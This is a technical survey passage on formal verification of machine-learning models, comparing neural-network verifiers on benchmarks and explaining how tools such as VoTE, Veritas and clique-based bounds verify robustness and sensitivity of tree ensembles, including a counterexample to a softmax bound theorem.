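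Results on components for physical systems are uneven too. One benchmark tests whether the predictions of networks that predict how to run a power grid can violate the grid's physical and operating limits by more than a tolerance. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 instances and NNV solved 19. For a set of networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, and the other nine remained undecided.

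### Is a full reachable set still worth computing?

The main argument for computing a reachable set is that it can be reused to check many properties, while branch and bound starts again for each one. Reuse only helps when the properties share an input region, and among the ten ACAS Xu properties, only 1 and 2 do. On the property 1 instances, NNV mostly took 19 to 40 seconds and PyRAT 1 to 3, so even if NNV could reuse its sets unchanged, it would need a dozen or more properties per region to be faster overall.

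Branch and bound may also be able to reuse work from earlier queries. If a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible in a given region, it remains impossible there whatever property is being checked. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* therefore carries the impossible combinations found in one query over to related queries. Its method can be added to any branch-and-bound verifier.

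A reachable set is more useful when an engineer does not yet know which properties to check. Plotting it shows how the outputs vary together, including any unexpected gaps. A bounding method can also outline the set by maximising the outputs in many directions, but this recovers only the convex hull. For the small network, the hull contains the point $(0.2, 3)$, which the exact set excludes because $y_2$ is at most 1.6 when $y_1 = 0.2$.

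Exact star sets also give every input that violates a property, whereas branch and bound normally stops at the first one it finds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, instead computes an enclosure around the unsafe inputs and repeatedly shrinks it. An engineer can use this enclosure to decide where to switch the network off, although it may also contain some safe inputs. An enclosure alone is not enough to measure how much of the region is unsafe or to show that every input in a set violates the property.

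Closed-loop analysis needs a set that contains every possible network output. If a network controls an aircraft's turn rate, for example, computing where the aircraft may go requires the set of possible turn rates, and a proof that a property holds does not provide it. This set can be approximate, and methods other than star sets can produce it. CROWN bounds each command between two linear functions of the state, which also preserves some of the relationship between the aircraft's position and the command.

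Star-set tools still do well on some benchmarks drawn from engineering. NNV and nnenum both solved all 62 instances of a Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose networks predict the remaining useful life of aircraft components, and all 60 instances of a benchmark based on a controller for taxiing aircraft. α,β-CROWN also solved every instance in both benchmarks, so the star-set tools added only an independent check.

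In other comparisons, the verifiers' strengths are more complementary. On ACAS Xu, NNV found all 47 violations but missed nine proofs, while NeuralSAT found all 139 proofs but missed three violations. Running both would have solved all 186 instances. This is little evidence for star sets, though, because NNV looks for violations by running the network on sample inputs before it computes any set. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed problems with known answers and varied what made them hard. They found that different verifiers perform poorly on different sources of difficulty, which is a better reason to keep more than one kind of verifier than the competition totals.

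## Tree ensembles as finite lists of boxes and outputs

A tree ensemble has a simpler reachable set than a ReLU network. Each tree is constant on each box of its partition, so the sum of the trees is constant on any region where no test in any tree changes its outcome. These regions are also boxes, and there are finitely many of them, so the reachable set is a finite list of points. A program can decide a property by producing this list and checking each entry, without polyhedra or linear programs, but the list can be extremely long.

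In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani introduced VoRF (Verifier of Random Forests), a tool that produces such lists. Its successor, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), also handles gradient boosting machines. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani chose tree models because they expected these to be easier to verify than neural networks, and they wanted a verification method simple enough that its implementation could itself be certified.

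### How VoTE walks the trees

A path combination consists of one root-to-leaf path from each tree. The inputs that follow a given path combination form an equivalence class, and they all receive the same output. VoTE lists the equivalence classes as pairs $(X_p, y_p)$, where $X_p$ is a box of inputs and $y_p$ is the output.

The program starts with the box of permitted inputs and an output of zero, and goes down the first tree. At a test $x_i \le c$, it splits the box at $x_i = c$ and takes each part down the matching branch. When it reaches a leaf, it adds the leaf's value to the output and repeats the process in the next tree with the narrowed box. After the last tree, it applies the post-processing function (division by the number of trees, for a random forest) and passes the box and output to a property checker. If they satisfy the property, the program goes back to the most recent untried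 branch. Otherwise it stops, and any point in the box is a counterexample.

When the box lies entirely on one side of $c$, one of the two parts is empty, and VoTE drops that branch immediately. If a path through the first tree of a 25-tree ensemble conflicts with a path through the second, VoTE therefore skips every combination of those two paths with paths through the other 23 trees.

The boxes that survive do not overlap, and together they fill the input region. Checking them all is therefore sound, and because the list is finite, the method is also complete (leaving aside rounding, since the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum). Each step takes very little computation. To see whether a branch is possible, VoTE compares $c$ with the box's lower and upper limits for input $i$. The program also needs little memory, because it works depth-first and stores only the untried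 branches along its current path, at most 500 for 25 trees of depth 20.

Running time is the problem. With $2^d$ leaves per tree, $B$ balanced trees of depth $d$ have

$$(2^d)^B = 2^{dB}$$

path combinations. With 25 trees of depth 10, this is $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$. The method is only practical if nearly all of these combinations are impossible.

Two trees with one test each illustrate the procedure. The first gives 1 if $x \le 0$ and 2 otherwise. The second gives 4 if $x \le 5$ and 3 otherwise. The ensemble adds their outputs.

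| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$, gives 1 | $x \le 5$, gives 4 | $x \le 0$ | 5 |
| $x \le 0$, gives 1 | $x > 5$, gives 3 | none | dropped |
| $x > 0$, gives 2 | $x \le 5$, gives 4 | $0 < x \le 5$ | 6 |
| $x > 0$, gives 2 | $x > 5$, gives 3 | $x > 5$ | 5 |

Three of the four combinations are possible, and the reachable set is $\{5, 6\}$. Two of the equivalence classes have the same output. This is harmless, and VoTE doesn't merge them.

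### Which branch first

VoRF always takes the left branch first, while VoTE starts with the smaller piece of the box. The order can help find a violation sooner, but it doesn't change the length of a proof, because a proof has to visit every equivalence class.

Taking the smaller piece first may help with local robustness, where the box is centred on a sample that the classifier usually gets right. Unless the first cut goes exactly through the middle, the sample ends up in the larger piece, so the smaller piece seems a better place to look for a misclassification. But this rule of thumb can also delay finding a violation. Suppose that $x$ ranges over $[-4, 8]$ in the example and the property is that the sum never exceeds 5. The violation is in the class $0 < x \le 5$, which VoRF's order reaches second. VoTE's order reaches it last, because the piece above 5 is shorter and goes first.

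### The quick bound

VoTE can check many properties without the list. It adds up the smallest leaf value from each tree to get a lower bound on the output, and the largest to get an upper bound. In the example, the bounds are $1 + 3 = 4$ and $2 + 4 = 6$. This is enough to prove that the output is at least 4, but not that it is at least 5, even though this is true. Proving that requires the exact method, because the lower bound of 4 comes from the combination that no input can follow.

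The quick bound requires reading each leaf once, so its running time is proportional to $B \cdot 2^d$ rather than $2^{dB}$. For 25 trees of depth 10, that means reading 25,600 leaves.

VoRF used a cruder bound, which ran from the smallest to the largest leaf value in the whole forest. This is valid for an average, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged. If the two example trees were a random forest, the true outputs would be 2.5 and 3. VoRF's bound would be $[1, 4]$ and VoTE's would be $[2, 3]$.

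When the leaves hold several numbers, one per class, VoTE does this for each class separately. Let $l$ be the list of summed minima and $u$ the list of summed maxima. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state as a theorem that

$$p(l) \le f(x) \le p(u)$$

holds in every entry and for every input, provided that the post-processing function $p$ is monotonic. The proof is short. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, the leaf's values lie between that tree's minima and maxima, and adding up the trees preserves the inequalities. The last step applies $p$ to all three sides. This requires $p$ to preserve order entry by entry: if no entry of $y$ is larger than the corresponding entry of $y'$, then no entry of $p(y)$ may be larger than the corresponding entry of $p(y')$.

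Division by the number of trees satisfies this condition, and so does doing nothing.

### Why the theorem fails for softmax

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also count softmax as monotonic, but the theorem fails for it. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising the sum for one class lowers the probability of all the others, and the proof depends on this never happening.

A single tree with two leaves gives a counterexample. Let the leaves be $(0, 10)$ and $(10, 0)$. The componentwise minima are $(0, 0)$ and the maxima are $(10, 10)$. Softmax maps both to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the theorem places the probability of each class in the interval $[0.5, 0.5]$. The tree's actual probabilities are about $(0.00005, 0.99995)$ and $(0.99995, 0.00005)$, all outside that interval. A verifier that relied on the theorem would certify that no class ever gets a probability above 0.6, although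 one class always does.

The mistake seems to come from a word with two meanings. For the claim about softmax, the VoTE paper cites Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, who do prove that softmax is monotone, but in the sense used for operators:

$$(F(z) - F(z'))^\top (z - z') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For a function of one number, this means that the function never decreases. For a function of several numbers, the condition applies only to a sum over all the entries, so an individual output can fall even when no input does. Going from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 10)$, the probability of the first class falls from 0.5 to nearly 0 although its own sum stays at 0. The expression above is about $10 \times 0.5 = 5$, so Gao and Pavel's condition holds here, but the one in the proof doesn't.

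The repair is simple. To find the highest possible probability of class $i$, put class $i$ at its maximum and all the others at their minimum. For the lowest, do the reverse:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{u_j - l_i}} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{l_j - u_i}}.$$

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives these bounds for neural networks, but they do not depend on where the sums come from. On the counterexample, the bounds are $[0.00005, 0.99995]$ for each class, which contains both true outputs.

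Wei and colleagues' version uses bounds on the differences between classes, which can be much tighter for trees. If the two leaves are changed to $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 10)$, the minima and maxima stay the same, so the formula above still gives $[0.00005, 0.99995]$. But both classes always have equal sums, so the true probability is always 0.5. A program that subtracts the two values inside each leaf before taking the minimum and maximum over the leaves finds a difference of 0 in both leaves and gets exactly 0.5. It still reads each leaf only once for each pair of classes.

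The error probably had little effect on the published results. The exact method is unaffected because it applies softmax to a single known sum for each equivalence class. A robustness check doesn't really need softmax, since softmax never changes which class has the highest score. The case studies used the quick bound mainly to check that every predicted probability lies in $[0, 1]$, which is always true after softmax, whatever the trees contain.

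Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that the quick bound was "too conservative" to prove this property for boosting machines. This contradicts the definition in their paper, under which $p(l)$ and $p(u)$ are outputs of softmax and so always lie in $[0, 1]$. The program presumably computed something else, perhaps using ordinary interval arithmetic, which divides the largest numerator by the smallest denominator. LeanCert's *Verified Softmax and LogSumExp*, the documentation of a library of machine-checked bounds, warns that this can give probabilities above 1. On the two-leaf tree, the upper bound would be $e^{10}/2$, or about 11,000. That bound is sound but too loose to be useful, so if the program computed it, the error would be in the theorem and not in the tool.

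Later publications on VoTE do not correct the claim. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), also by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, restates the algorithm and correctly requires only that the bound be conservative, meaning that it contains every true output. But it still includes softmax among the post-processing functions without giving a bound that meets this requirement. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) mostly avoids the issue by concentrating on two-class problems, where the trees' outputs add up to a single number $z$ and the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. The sigmoid increases with $z$, so the original theorem applies.

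Even a simple verifier can have bugs. Törnblom compared VoTE with Silva, an independently written tool for the same kind of model. According to the project's summary, Linköping University's *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models*, the two tools gave different robustness figures, and tracing the differences uncovered bugs in both. This is a good reason to check important results with a second tool. It is also a reason to doubt that a method this simple would be easy to certify, though bugs in a few thousand lines of tree-walking code are presumably easier to find than bugs in a linear program solver.

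### Vehicle collisions

In the first case study, the ensemble predicts whether two vehicles moving along curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. The data came from a simulator that Ehlers had written for a study of neural-network verification. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated 30,000 training samples, ten times as many as Ehlers, because the amount of training data limits how large a tree can grow. They kept another 3,000 samples for testing.

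They then checked local robustness around every test sample, letting each normalised input change by up to 0.05. A sample counts as robust if the ensemble gives the correct answer throughout this region. For the ensembles of 20 to 25 trees in the VoTE paper, checking all the samples took 1 to 2,520 seconds, and 29.5% to 50.3% of them were robust.

In a follow-up paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani combine the exact method with the quick bound. As a baseline, they give times for the exact method alone, measured on a desktop processor with 16 GB of memory.

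| Depth | Trees | Forest: accuracy | Forest: robust | Forest: exact method | Boosting: accuracy | Boosting: robust | Boosting: exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 85.8% | 65.6% | 2 s | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s |
| 5 | 25 | 85.7% | 65.5% | 4 s | 93.8% | 40.4% | 3 s |
| 10 | 20 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 s | 95.5% | 34.4% | 23 s |
| 10 | 25 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 285 s | 95.6% | 34.0% | 64 s |
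| 15 | 20 | 93.0% | 34.1% | 271 s | 95.6% | 34.0% | 213 s |
| 15 | 25 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 1,637 s | 96.0% | 34.0% | 576 s |

These times are practical, since even the slowest run in the table took about half a second per sample. VoTE was also somewhat faster than its predecessor, VoRF, which took 449 seconds for a forest with 25 trees of depth 10 on the same model of processor.

Deeper forests are more accurate but much less robust. With 25 trees of depth 15, the forest classifies 93% of the samples correctly, but for 58% of all samples it classifies the sample correctly and assigns a different class somewhere within 0.05 of it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspect that the deeper trees overfit to noise-free training data, and suggest adding noisy examples to the training set.

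That would probably raise the percentages, but not all of the missing robustness is a defect. Some pairs of vehicles only just miss each other, and a small change in speed or direction would make them collide. A perfect predictor would fail the robustness test at these samples. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that the property only makes sense for points farther than the margin from a boundary between classes. Without knowing how many of the 3,000 samples are closer than that, it is hard to tell how much of the missing robustness is due to the model and how much to the problem itself. Noisy training examples have the same weakness, since they train the model to keep its prediction the same under small changes, which is wrong near a true boundary.

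VoRF also used the quick bound to verify that all of the forest's predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which took a fraction of a second even for the largest forests. This is a weak test, because the leaves of a random forest already contain probabilities, and an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

### Handwritten digits

The second case study uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the ensemble has 784 inputs instead of six. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used 15% of the images for testing and let each pixel become brighter or darker by at most one grey level out of 256, a change too small to see.

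The exact method could not handle noise in all 784 pixels at once. The noise was therefore restricted to a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which moved across the image one pixel at a time while the rest of the image stayed unchanged. An image is robust if noise in the window cannot cause a misclassification at any position.

VoRF's largest forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, was robust on 83.7% of the test images and had an accuracy of 96.4%. The analysis took 17,411 seconds (nearly five hours), or roughly three milliseconds for each of the 576 window positions in each of about 10,500 images. Changing a single pixel was enough to make some images fail. The larger digit forests were more robust than the smaller ones, unlike the collision forests. With ten trees of depth 10, only 65.8% of the images passed.

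VoTE's exact method later produced these times on the same problem:

| Depth | Trees | Random forest | Boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 236 s | 66 s |
| 5 | 50 | 21,041 s | 122 s |
| 5 | 75 | stopped after 7 hours | 191 s |
| 10 | 25 | 1,118 s | 107 s |
| 10 | 50 | stopped after 7 hours | 287 s |
| 10 | 75 | stopped after 7 hours | 689 s |

The number of trees in a forest affects verification time far more than their depth does. Starting from 25 trees of depth 5, doubling the number of trees multiplied the time by almost 90, while doubling the depth multiplied it by less than five.

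Robustness to noise within a window is a much weaker property than robustness to real camera noise, which affects the whole image. Even if each window is proven safe separately, small changes in several windows can still add up to a misclassification. Using the quick bound, the follow-up was able to check noise on all pixels for the forest with 25 trees of depth 10, and the share of robust images fell from 74.8% to 25.7%.

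Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also tried to list every equivalence class of a digit forest, with no restriction on the input. They succeeded for forests of one to four trees of depth 10, but gave up on five trees after 72 hours. For the collision forests, whose trees had the same depth, they completed the list with 25 trees.

### Why shared inputs decide the outcome

The two case studies differ so much because paths from different trees can conflict only if they test the same input. If one tree requires $x_3 \le 0.2$ and another requires $x_3 > 0.6$, VoTE drops the combination. If the second tree tests $x_4$ instead, both conditions can hold, and VoTE has to keep exploring the combination.

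A rough calculation shows how often this happens. Take two paths with ten tests each, which makes 100 pairs of tests, and suppose that the trees pick their inputs at random. With six inputs, about 17 of these pairs test the same input. With 784 inputs, the expected number is 0.13, so most pairs of paths have nothing in common and cannot conflict. (Real digit forests prefer informative pixels near the middle of the image, which makes conflicts somewhat more likely than this.)

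The number of inputs also puts a firm limit on the length of the list. All the tests on one input cut its range into intervals, and together the intervals of all the inputs form a grid. No test changes its outcome within a cell of the grid, so every equivalence class consists of one or more whole cells. If there are $m$ tests in total and $n$ inputs, the number of cells is at most

$$\left(\frac{m}{n} + 1\right)^n.$$

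A forest of 25 trees of depth 10 has at most 25,575 tests. With six inputs, the grid has at most about $6 \times 10^{21}$ cells, which is far too many to list but much smaller than the $10^{75}$ path combinations. More importantly, this limit grows only as the sixth power of the number of trees. The grid doesn't help with the digit forests. Four trees of depth 10 have up to 4,092 tests on 784 pixels, and the formula allows more than $10^{600}$ cells. The number of path combinations gives a much lower limit of $2^{40}$, about a trillion, but a fifth tree can multiply it by 1,024.

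VoRF's measurements fit this picture. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the number of equivalence classes on the collision data as growing exponentially, but they also note that the growth slowed with every added tree. For forests of depth 10, the robustness check took 1, 11, 84 and 449 seconds with 10, 15, 20 and 25 trees. The last two increases are factors of 7.6 and 5.3, whereas exponential growth would have given the same factor each time. If the number of classes grows like $B^6$ and the work per class like $B$, the time grows like $B^7$, which predicts factors of 7.5 and 4.8. Such close agreement is probably partly coincidental, since the argument is crude and the check covers small regions and stops early when it finds a violation. Still, a power law clearly describes these times better than an exponential does. For the digit forests, the number of classes showed no sign of levelling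 off.

This also explains why the 5 × 5 window works. Every test on one of the 759 fixed pixels has only one possible outcome. A test on a pixel inside the window can have both outcomes only if its threshold lies within one grey level of the pixel's value. A tree of depth 10 may then have only a few reachable leaves.

Boosting machines were probably fast to verify on the digit data because of how their trees are built. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained them with the library CatBoost, which by default uses the same test at every node of a given depth, so a tree of depth 10 contains ten different tests. A random forest tree of that depth can contain 1,023. If 25 CatBoost trees spread their 250 tests evenly over the image, only about eight fall inside any one window, which leaves at most 256 combinations to check. On the collision data, 250 tests limit the grid to about $6 \times 10^9$ cells,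 a trillion times fewer than for the forest.

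## Verifying larger tree ensembles: hardness, bounds and search

Practical ensembles often have hundreds of trees, which can be far too many for VoTE's exact method. Verifiers for larger models avoid listing every equivalence class by either giving the problem to a general-purpose optimiser or computing bounds and tightening them only as far as needed to check the property.

### One tree is easy, many are hard

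Computing the local robustness of a single tree takes one pass through its nodes. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the size of the smallest change that moves an input into that box is the largest distance it has to move along any axis. If the input is $(0.3, 0.6)$ and a leaf requires $x_1 > 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$, the distances are 0.2 and 0.1, so changing each coordinate by just over 0.2 at most is enough. The smallest such size over all leaves that predict another class is the exact radius within which the tree is robust. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes this radius in time proportional to the size of the tree.

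In an ensemble, the worst leaf of one tree may be incompatible with the worst leaf of another, and finding the worst compatible combination is hard. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input gives a positive output is NP-complete. Like the proof for ReLU networks, theirs starts from 3-SAT. An input above 0.5 stands for true, and each of the $m$ clauses becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables. The one leaf reached when the clause is false has the value $-m$, and all other leaves have the value 1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the trees add up to $m$. If any clause is false, the sum is at most $-m + (m - 1) = -1$. A positive output therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The proof doesn't need to constrain the inputs to be close to 0 or 1, because the trees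 only test which side of 0.5 they are on.

These trees have depth three, so the problem can be hard even when trees are shallow. It is easy at depth one, where every tree has a single test, because the ensemble is then a sum of functions of one input each, which a program can maximise separately. Limiting the number of inputs $d$ also helps in theory, just as it limits the number of equivalence classes. For $B$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each, Chen and colleagues bound the running time by the smaller of $n^B$ and $(2Bn)^d$, up to a constant factor.

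### Handing the problem to an optimiser

Kantchelian and colleagues also translated the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The two small trees of the previous section show how. The first gives 1 if $x \le 0$ and 2 otherwise, and the second gives 4 if $x \le 5$ and 3 otherwise. Let $p_0$ be 1 if $x \le 0$ and 0 if not, and let $p_5$ do the same for $x \le 5$. The sum of the trees is then

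$$p_0 + 2(1 - p_0) + 4p_5 + 3(1 - p_5) = 5 - p_0 + p_5.$$

Setting $p_0 = 1$ and $p_5 = 0$ would give an output of 4, but no number is both at most 0 and greater than 5. The constraint $p_0 \le p_5$ rules out this assignment, leaving 5 and 6 as the possible outputs. In deeper trees, every leaf has its own variable, and further constraints ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is active and that it agrees with the tests above it. Trees that share a test share its variable. The optimiser then looks for the closest input that the ensemble classifies differently.

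The program is about as large as the ensemble, but solving it can take exponential time. Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi to find the exact smallest change for 100 images of handwritten twos and sixes. Their models included a boosting machine with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22, both far larger than any ensemble VoTE later enumerated. The two tree ensembles were the least robust of the seven models they compared, although they misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images.

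They then trained a new boosting machine on more than 11 million altered images. It had 1,000 trees of depth 6, and the optimiser was still searching after a day. The training made the model more robust to changes in a few pixels but less robust by the three other measures of distance.

### Cliques of boxes

Chen and colleagues turned the ensemble into a graph. Each leaf whose box intersects the input region becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. A clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds exactly to a combination of paths that some input follows.

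This works because the sets are boxes. If several intervals on a line overlap pairwise, the largest lower end lies below the smallest upper end, so they all share a point. Applying this to each axis shows that boxes that overlap pairwise all share a point. Other shapes may not. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet, but no point lies on all three.

Suppose we add a third tree to the example, which gives 0 if $x \le 8$ and 2 otherwise, and want an upper bound on the sum. VoTE's quick bound adds the largest leaf of each tree, which gives $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$. The algorithm then tightens the bound by merging trees. The second and third trees have three compatible pairs of leaves, with sums of 4, 3 and 5. The fourth pair would give 6, but it requires $x \le 5$ and $x > 8$. The merged tree therefore contributes at most 5, and the bound falls to $2 + 5 = 7$, which is the true maximum. Merging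 the first and second trees instead would leave the bound at $6 + 2 = 8$.

The full algorithm merges trees in small groups, then repeatedly merges the groups. Each level of merging gives a valid bound, which is exact once only one group remains. Chen and colleagues usually stopped after one to three levels. The table gives their 2019 results for boosting machines with ordinary training. The radius is the largest change per input for which the method proves robustness, and the table shows it as a share of the exact radius.

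| Data | Exact: time per example | Clique bound: time | Clique bound: radius | Linear relaxation: time | Linear relaxation: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% | 0.009 s | 30% |
| Web spam | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% | 40 s | 26% |
| Handwritten digits | 367 s | 5.1 s | 100% | 332 s | 27% |
| Forest cover type | 355 s | 3.4 s | 79% | 154 s | 18% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% | 50 min | 13% |

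For the last three rows, the exact method ran on only 50 of the 500 examples, so the percentages are approximate. The linear relaxation is the mixed-integer program with its integer variables allowed to take fractional values. It was nearly as slow as the exact method here and proved very little, although most neural-network verification is based on linear relaxations. On the largest digit model, with 200 trees and robust training, the clique bound proved that 78% of test images keep their correct class when every pixel changes by up to a fifth of its range. It took 12.6 seconds per image, and the exact method took about ten minutes.

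### Searching the best combinations first

Merging $B$ trees takes at most about $\log_2 B$ levels, but each takes far more work than the last, so on larger models the algorithm often stops after a few. It also merges trees whether or not this will improve the bound. *Veritas*, the tool described in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), takes much smaller steps and chooses them by their bounds.

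Veritas fixes one leaf per tree, taking the trees in order. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the leaves fixed so far and the largest compatible leaf value from each remaining tree. It then continues with the partial combination that has the highest total. The search on the three small trees goes as follows.

| Combination extended | Resulting box | Fixed so far | Best case for the rest | Bound |
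|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all $x$ | 0 | 2 + 4 + 2 | 8 |
| all $x$ | $x \le 0$ | 1 | 4 + 0 | 5 |
| all $x$ | $x > 0$ | 2 | 4 + 2 | 8 |
| $x > 0$ | $0 < x \le 5$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $x > 0$ | $x > 5$ | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| $x > 5$ | $5 < x \le 8$ | 5 | none left | 5 |
| $x > 5$ | $x > 8$ | 7 | none left | 7 |

The last combination is complete and no other has a higher bound, so 7 is the maximum. Veritas did not have to search the region $x \le 0$. If it runs out of time, the highest bound in its queue is still a valid upper bound on the output.

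To find concrete inputs early, Veritas can multiply the best-case estimate by a factor $\epsilon$ below 1, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is then at most the value found divided by $\epsilon$. This bound requires non-negative partial sums, but boosted trees often have negative leaves. Suppose one tree gives $-10$ for $x \le 0$ and 0 otherwise, and a second gives 20 for $x \le 0$ and 1 otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the search scores the left side at $-10 + 10 = 0$ and the right side at $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$. It goes right and returns 1, which gives a bound of 2, although the true maximum is 10. Adding a constant to all leaves of a tree so that none is negative makes the bound valid.

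Devos and colleagues report that Veritas was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and solved more problems exactly. Veritas can also search for two inputs at once and maximise the difference between their outputs, which is needed to check the sensitivity properties below.

The abstraction-refinement version of VoTE uses similar bounds but searches depth-first. After each tree, it bounds the sum of the remaining trees and stops if the bound is enough to decide whether the property holds in the current box. To prove that the three small trees never sum to more than 7, it needs only the first tree for $x \le 0$ and the first two for everything else. Stopping early made it possible to check noise on whole digit images. Depth-first search avoids Veritas's queue, which can grow very large, but it may spend a long time on boxes that a best-first search would leave until last.

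Silva, the tool whose results exposed bugs in VoTE, uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on simple sets instead of single values. Ranzato and Zanella published Silva in 2020 and used boxes as the sets. Boxes suit trees well because following a branch loses no precision. Combining the trees does lose precision, but Silva can recover it by splitting the box further.

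### Training ensembles that are easier to verify

All these methods can still take exponential time, because changing one input can affect several trees at once. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed training large-spread ensembles to prevent this. In such an ensemble, whenever two trees test the same input, their thresholds are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change per input that the robustness property allows.

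Each input can then move only within an interval of length $2\epsilon$, which contains thresholds from at most one tree. Changing an input therefore affects at most one tree, and every combination of individually reachable leaves is possible. In the graph of Chen and colleagues, any two leaves from different trees would be joined. This makes the quick bound exact when it is restricted to reachable leaves, and one pass through each tree is enough to compute it.

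This restricts what the ensemble can learn. With inputs scaled to $[0, 1]$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, as in the vehicle collision study, at most ten trees can test any one input. With six inputs, 25 trees could therefore test an average of at most 2.4 inputs each. For the digits, with 784 pixels and a change of one grey level, up to 128 trees could test the same pixel, so the restriction would hardly matter. Calzavara and colleagues reported verification within seconds and some loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs, which they considered acceptable. The guarantee applies only to changes up to $\epsilon$, which a developer has to choose before training.

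Ordinary training methods also differ in how easy their models are to verify. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, trained eight kinds of ensemble on six data sets and verified them with Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding and the open-source optimiser SCIP. On each data set, the slowest kind took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. Verifying boosting machines usually took about a tenth as long as verifying random forests. Model size may explain part of these differences, because Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each method.

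The models that were quickest to verify were also among the least robust, but robustness does not always make verification slower. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, robust training slowed the exact method on four data sets and sped it up on five. Robust training can also prevent large losses of accuracy under attack. On a fraud-detection data set, the accuracy of Gerlach and colleagues' ordinary forest fell from 77% to 10% when an attacker could change each input by 0.00015. A robust forest that took 2.5 seconds to train kept an accuracy of 76% under the same attack.

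### Sensitivity to chosen inputs

Sensitivity, unlike local robustness, concerns the whole input space. A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can receive very different outputs. Researchers usually choose features such as age or race, because a model that reacts to them may be unfair. In a control system, the chosen feature could be the reading of a sensor that might fail.

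Ahmad and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem is NP-hard and built a tool that finds such a pair by translating the ensemble into linear constraints on true-or-false variables. A single pair gives little information about how common such pairs are, so Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the affected regions in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*. The thresholds of all the trees form a grid, and they call a cell sensitive if changing only the chosen features leads to another cell whose output differs by more than a given gap. In their example, two features with two thresholds each give nine cells. Crossing one threshold of the first feature changes the output from $-15$ to 70. This difference of 85 exceeds the gap of 80, so these two cells are sensitive and the other seven are not.

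Their tool, XCount, considers each pair of settings of the chosen features separately. Fixing these settings removes many branches from the trees. XCount then represents the difference between the two outputs as a decision diagram, a compact graph that merges identical subtrees, and counts the solutions. The same cell can appear in several pairs, so adding up the counts could include it more than once. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the cells found so far, removes duplicates and estimates the total from the sample. In the experiments, the estimate was guaranteed to lie within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

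Naik and colleagues tested 3,194 problems on ensembles with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, allowing half an hour and 4 GB of memory for each problem. XCount solved 1,552 of them, and the best general-purpose counting tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems whose ensembles had more than 400 distinct thresholds.

The count ignores the size of each cell, which matters for safety. A sliver between two nearly equal thresholds counts as much as a cell that covers half the input space. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, but the share of cells where it is sensitive can be very different from the share of inputs.

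*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) instead measures the share of the input space, by volume, that is fair. Its tool, BoxQTE, examines the equivalence classes, which are boxes in the input space, one by one. For each box, it uses a constraint solver to find every box with the opposite prediction that a permitted change could reach, then computes how much of the original box is affected. Users can ignore low-confidence predictions and allow small changes in the other features. BoxQTE can give lower and upper bounds on the fair share at any time, and the gap between them shrinks as it examines more boxes.

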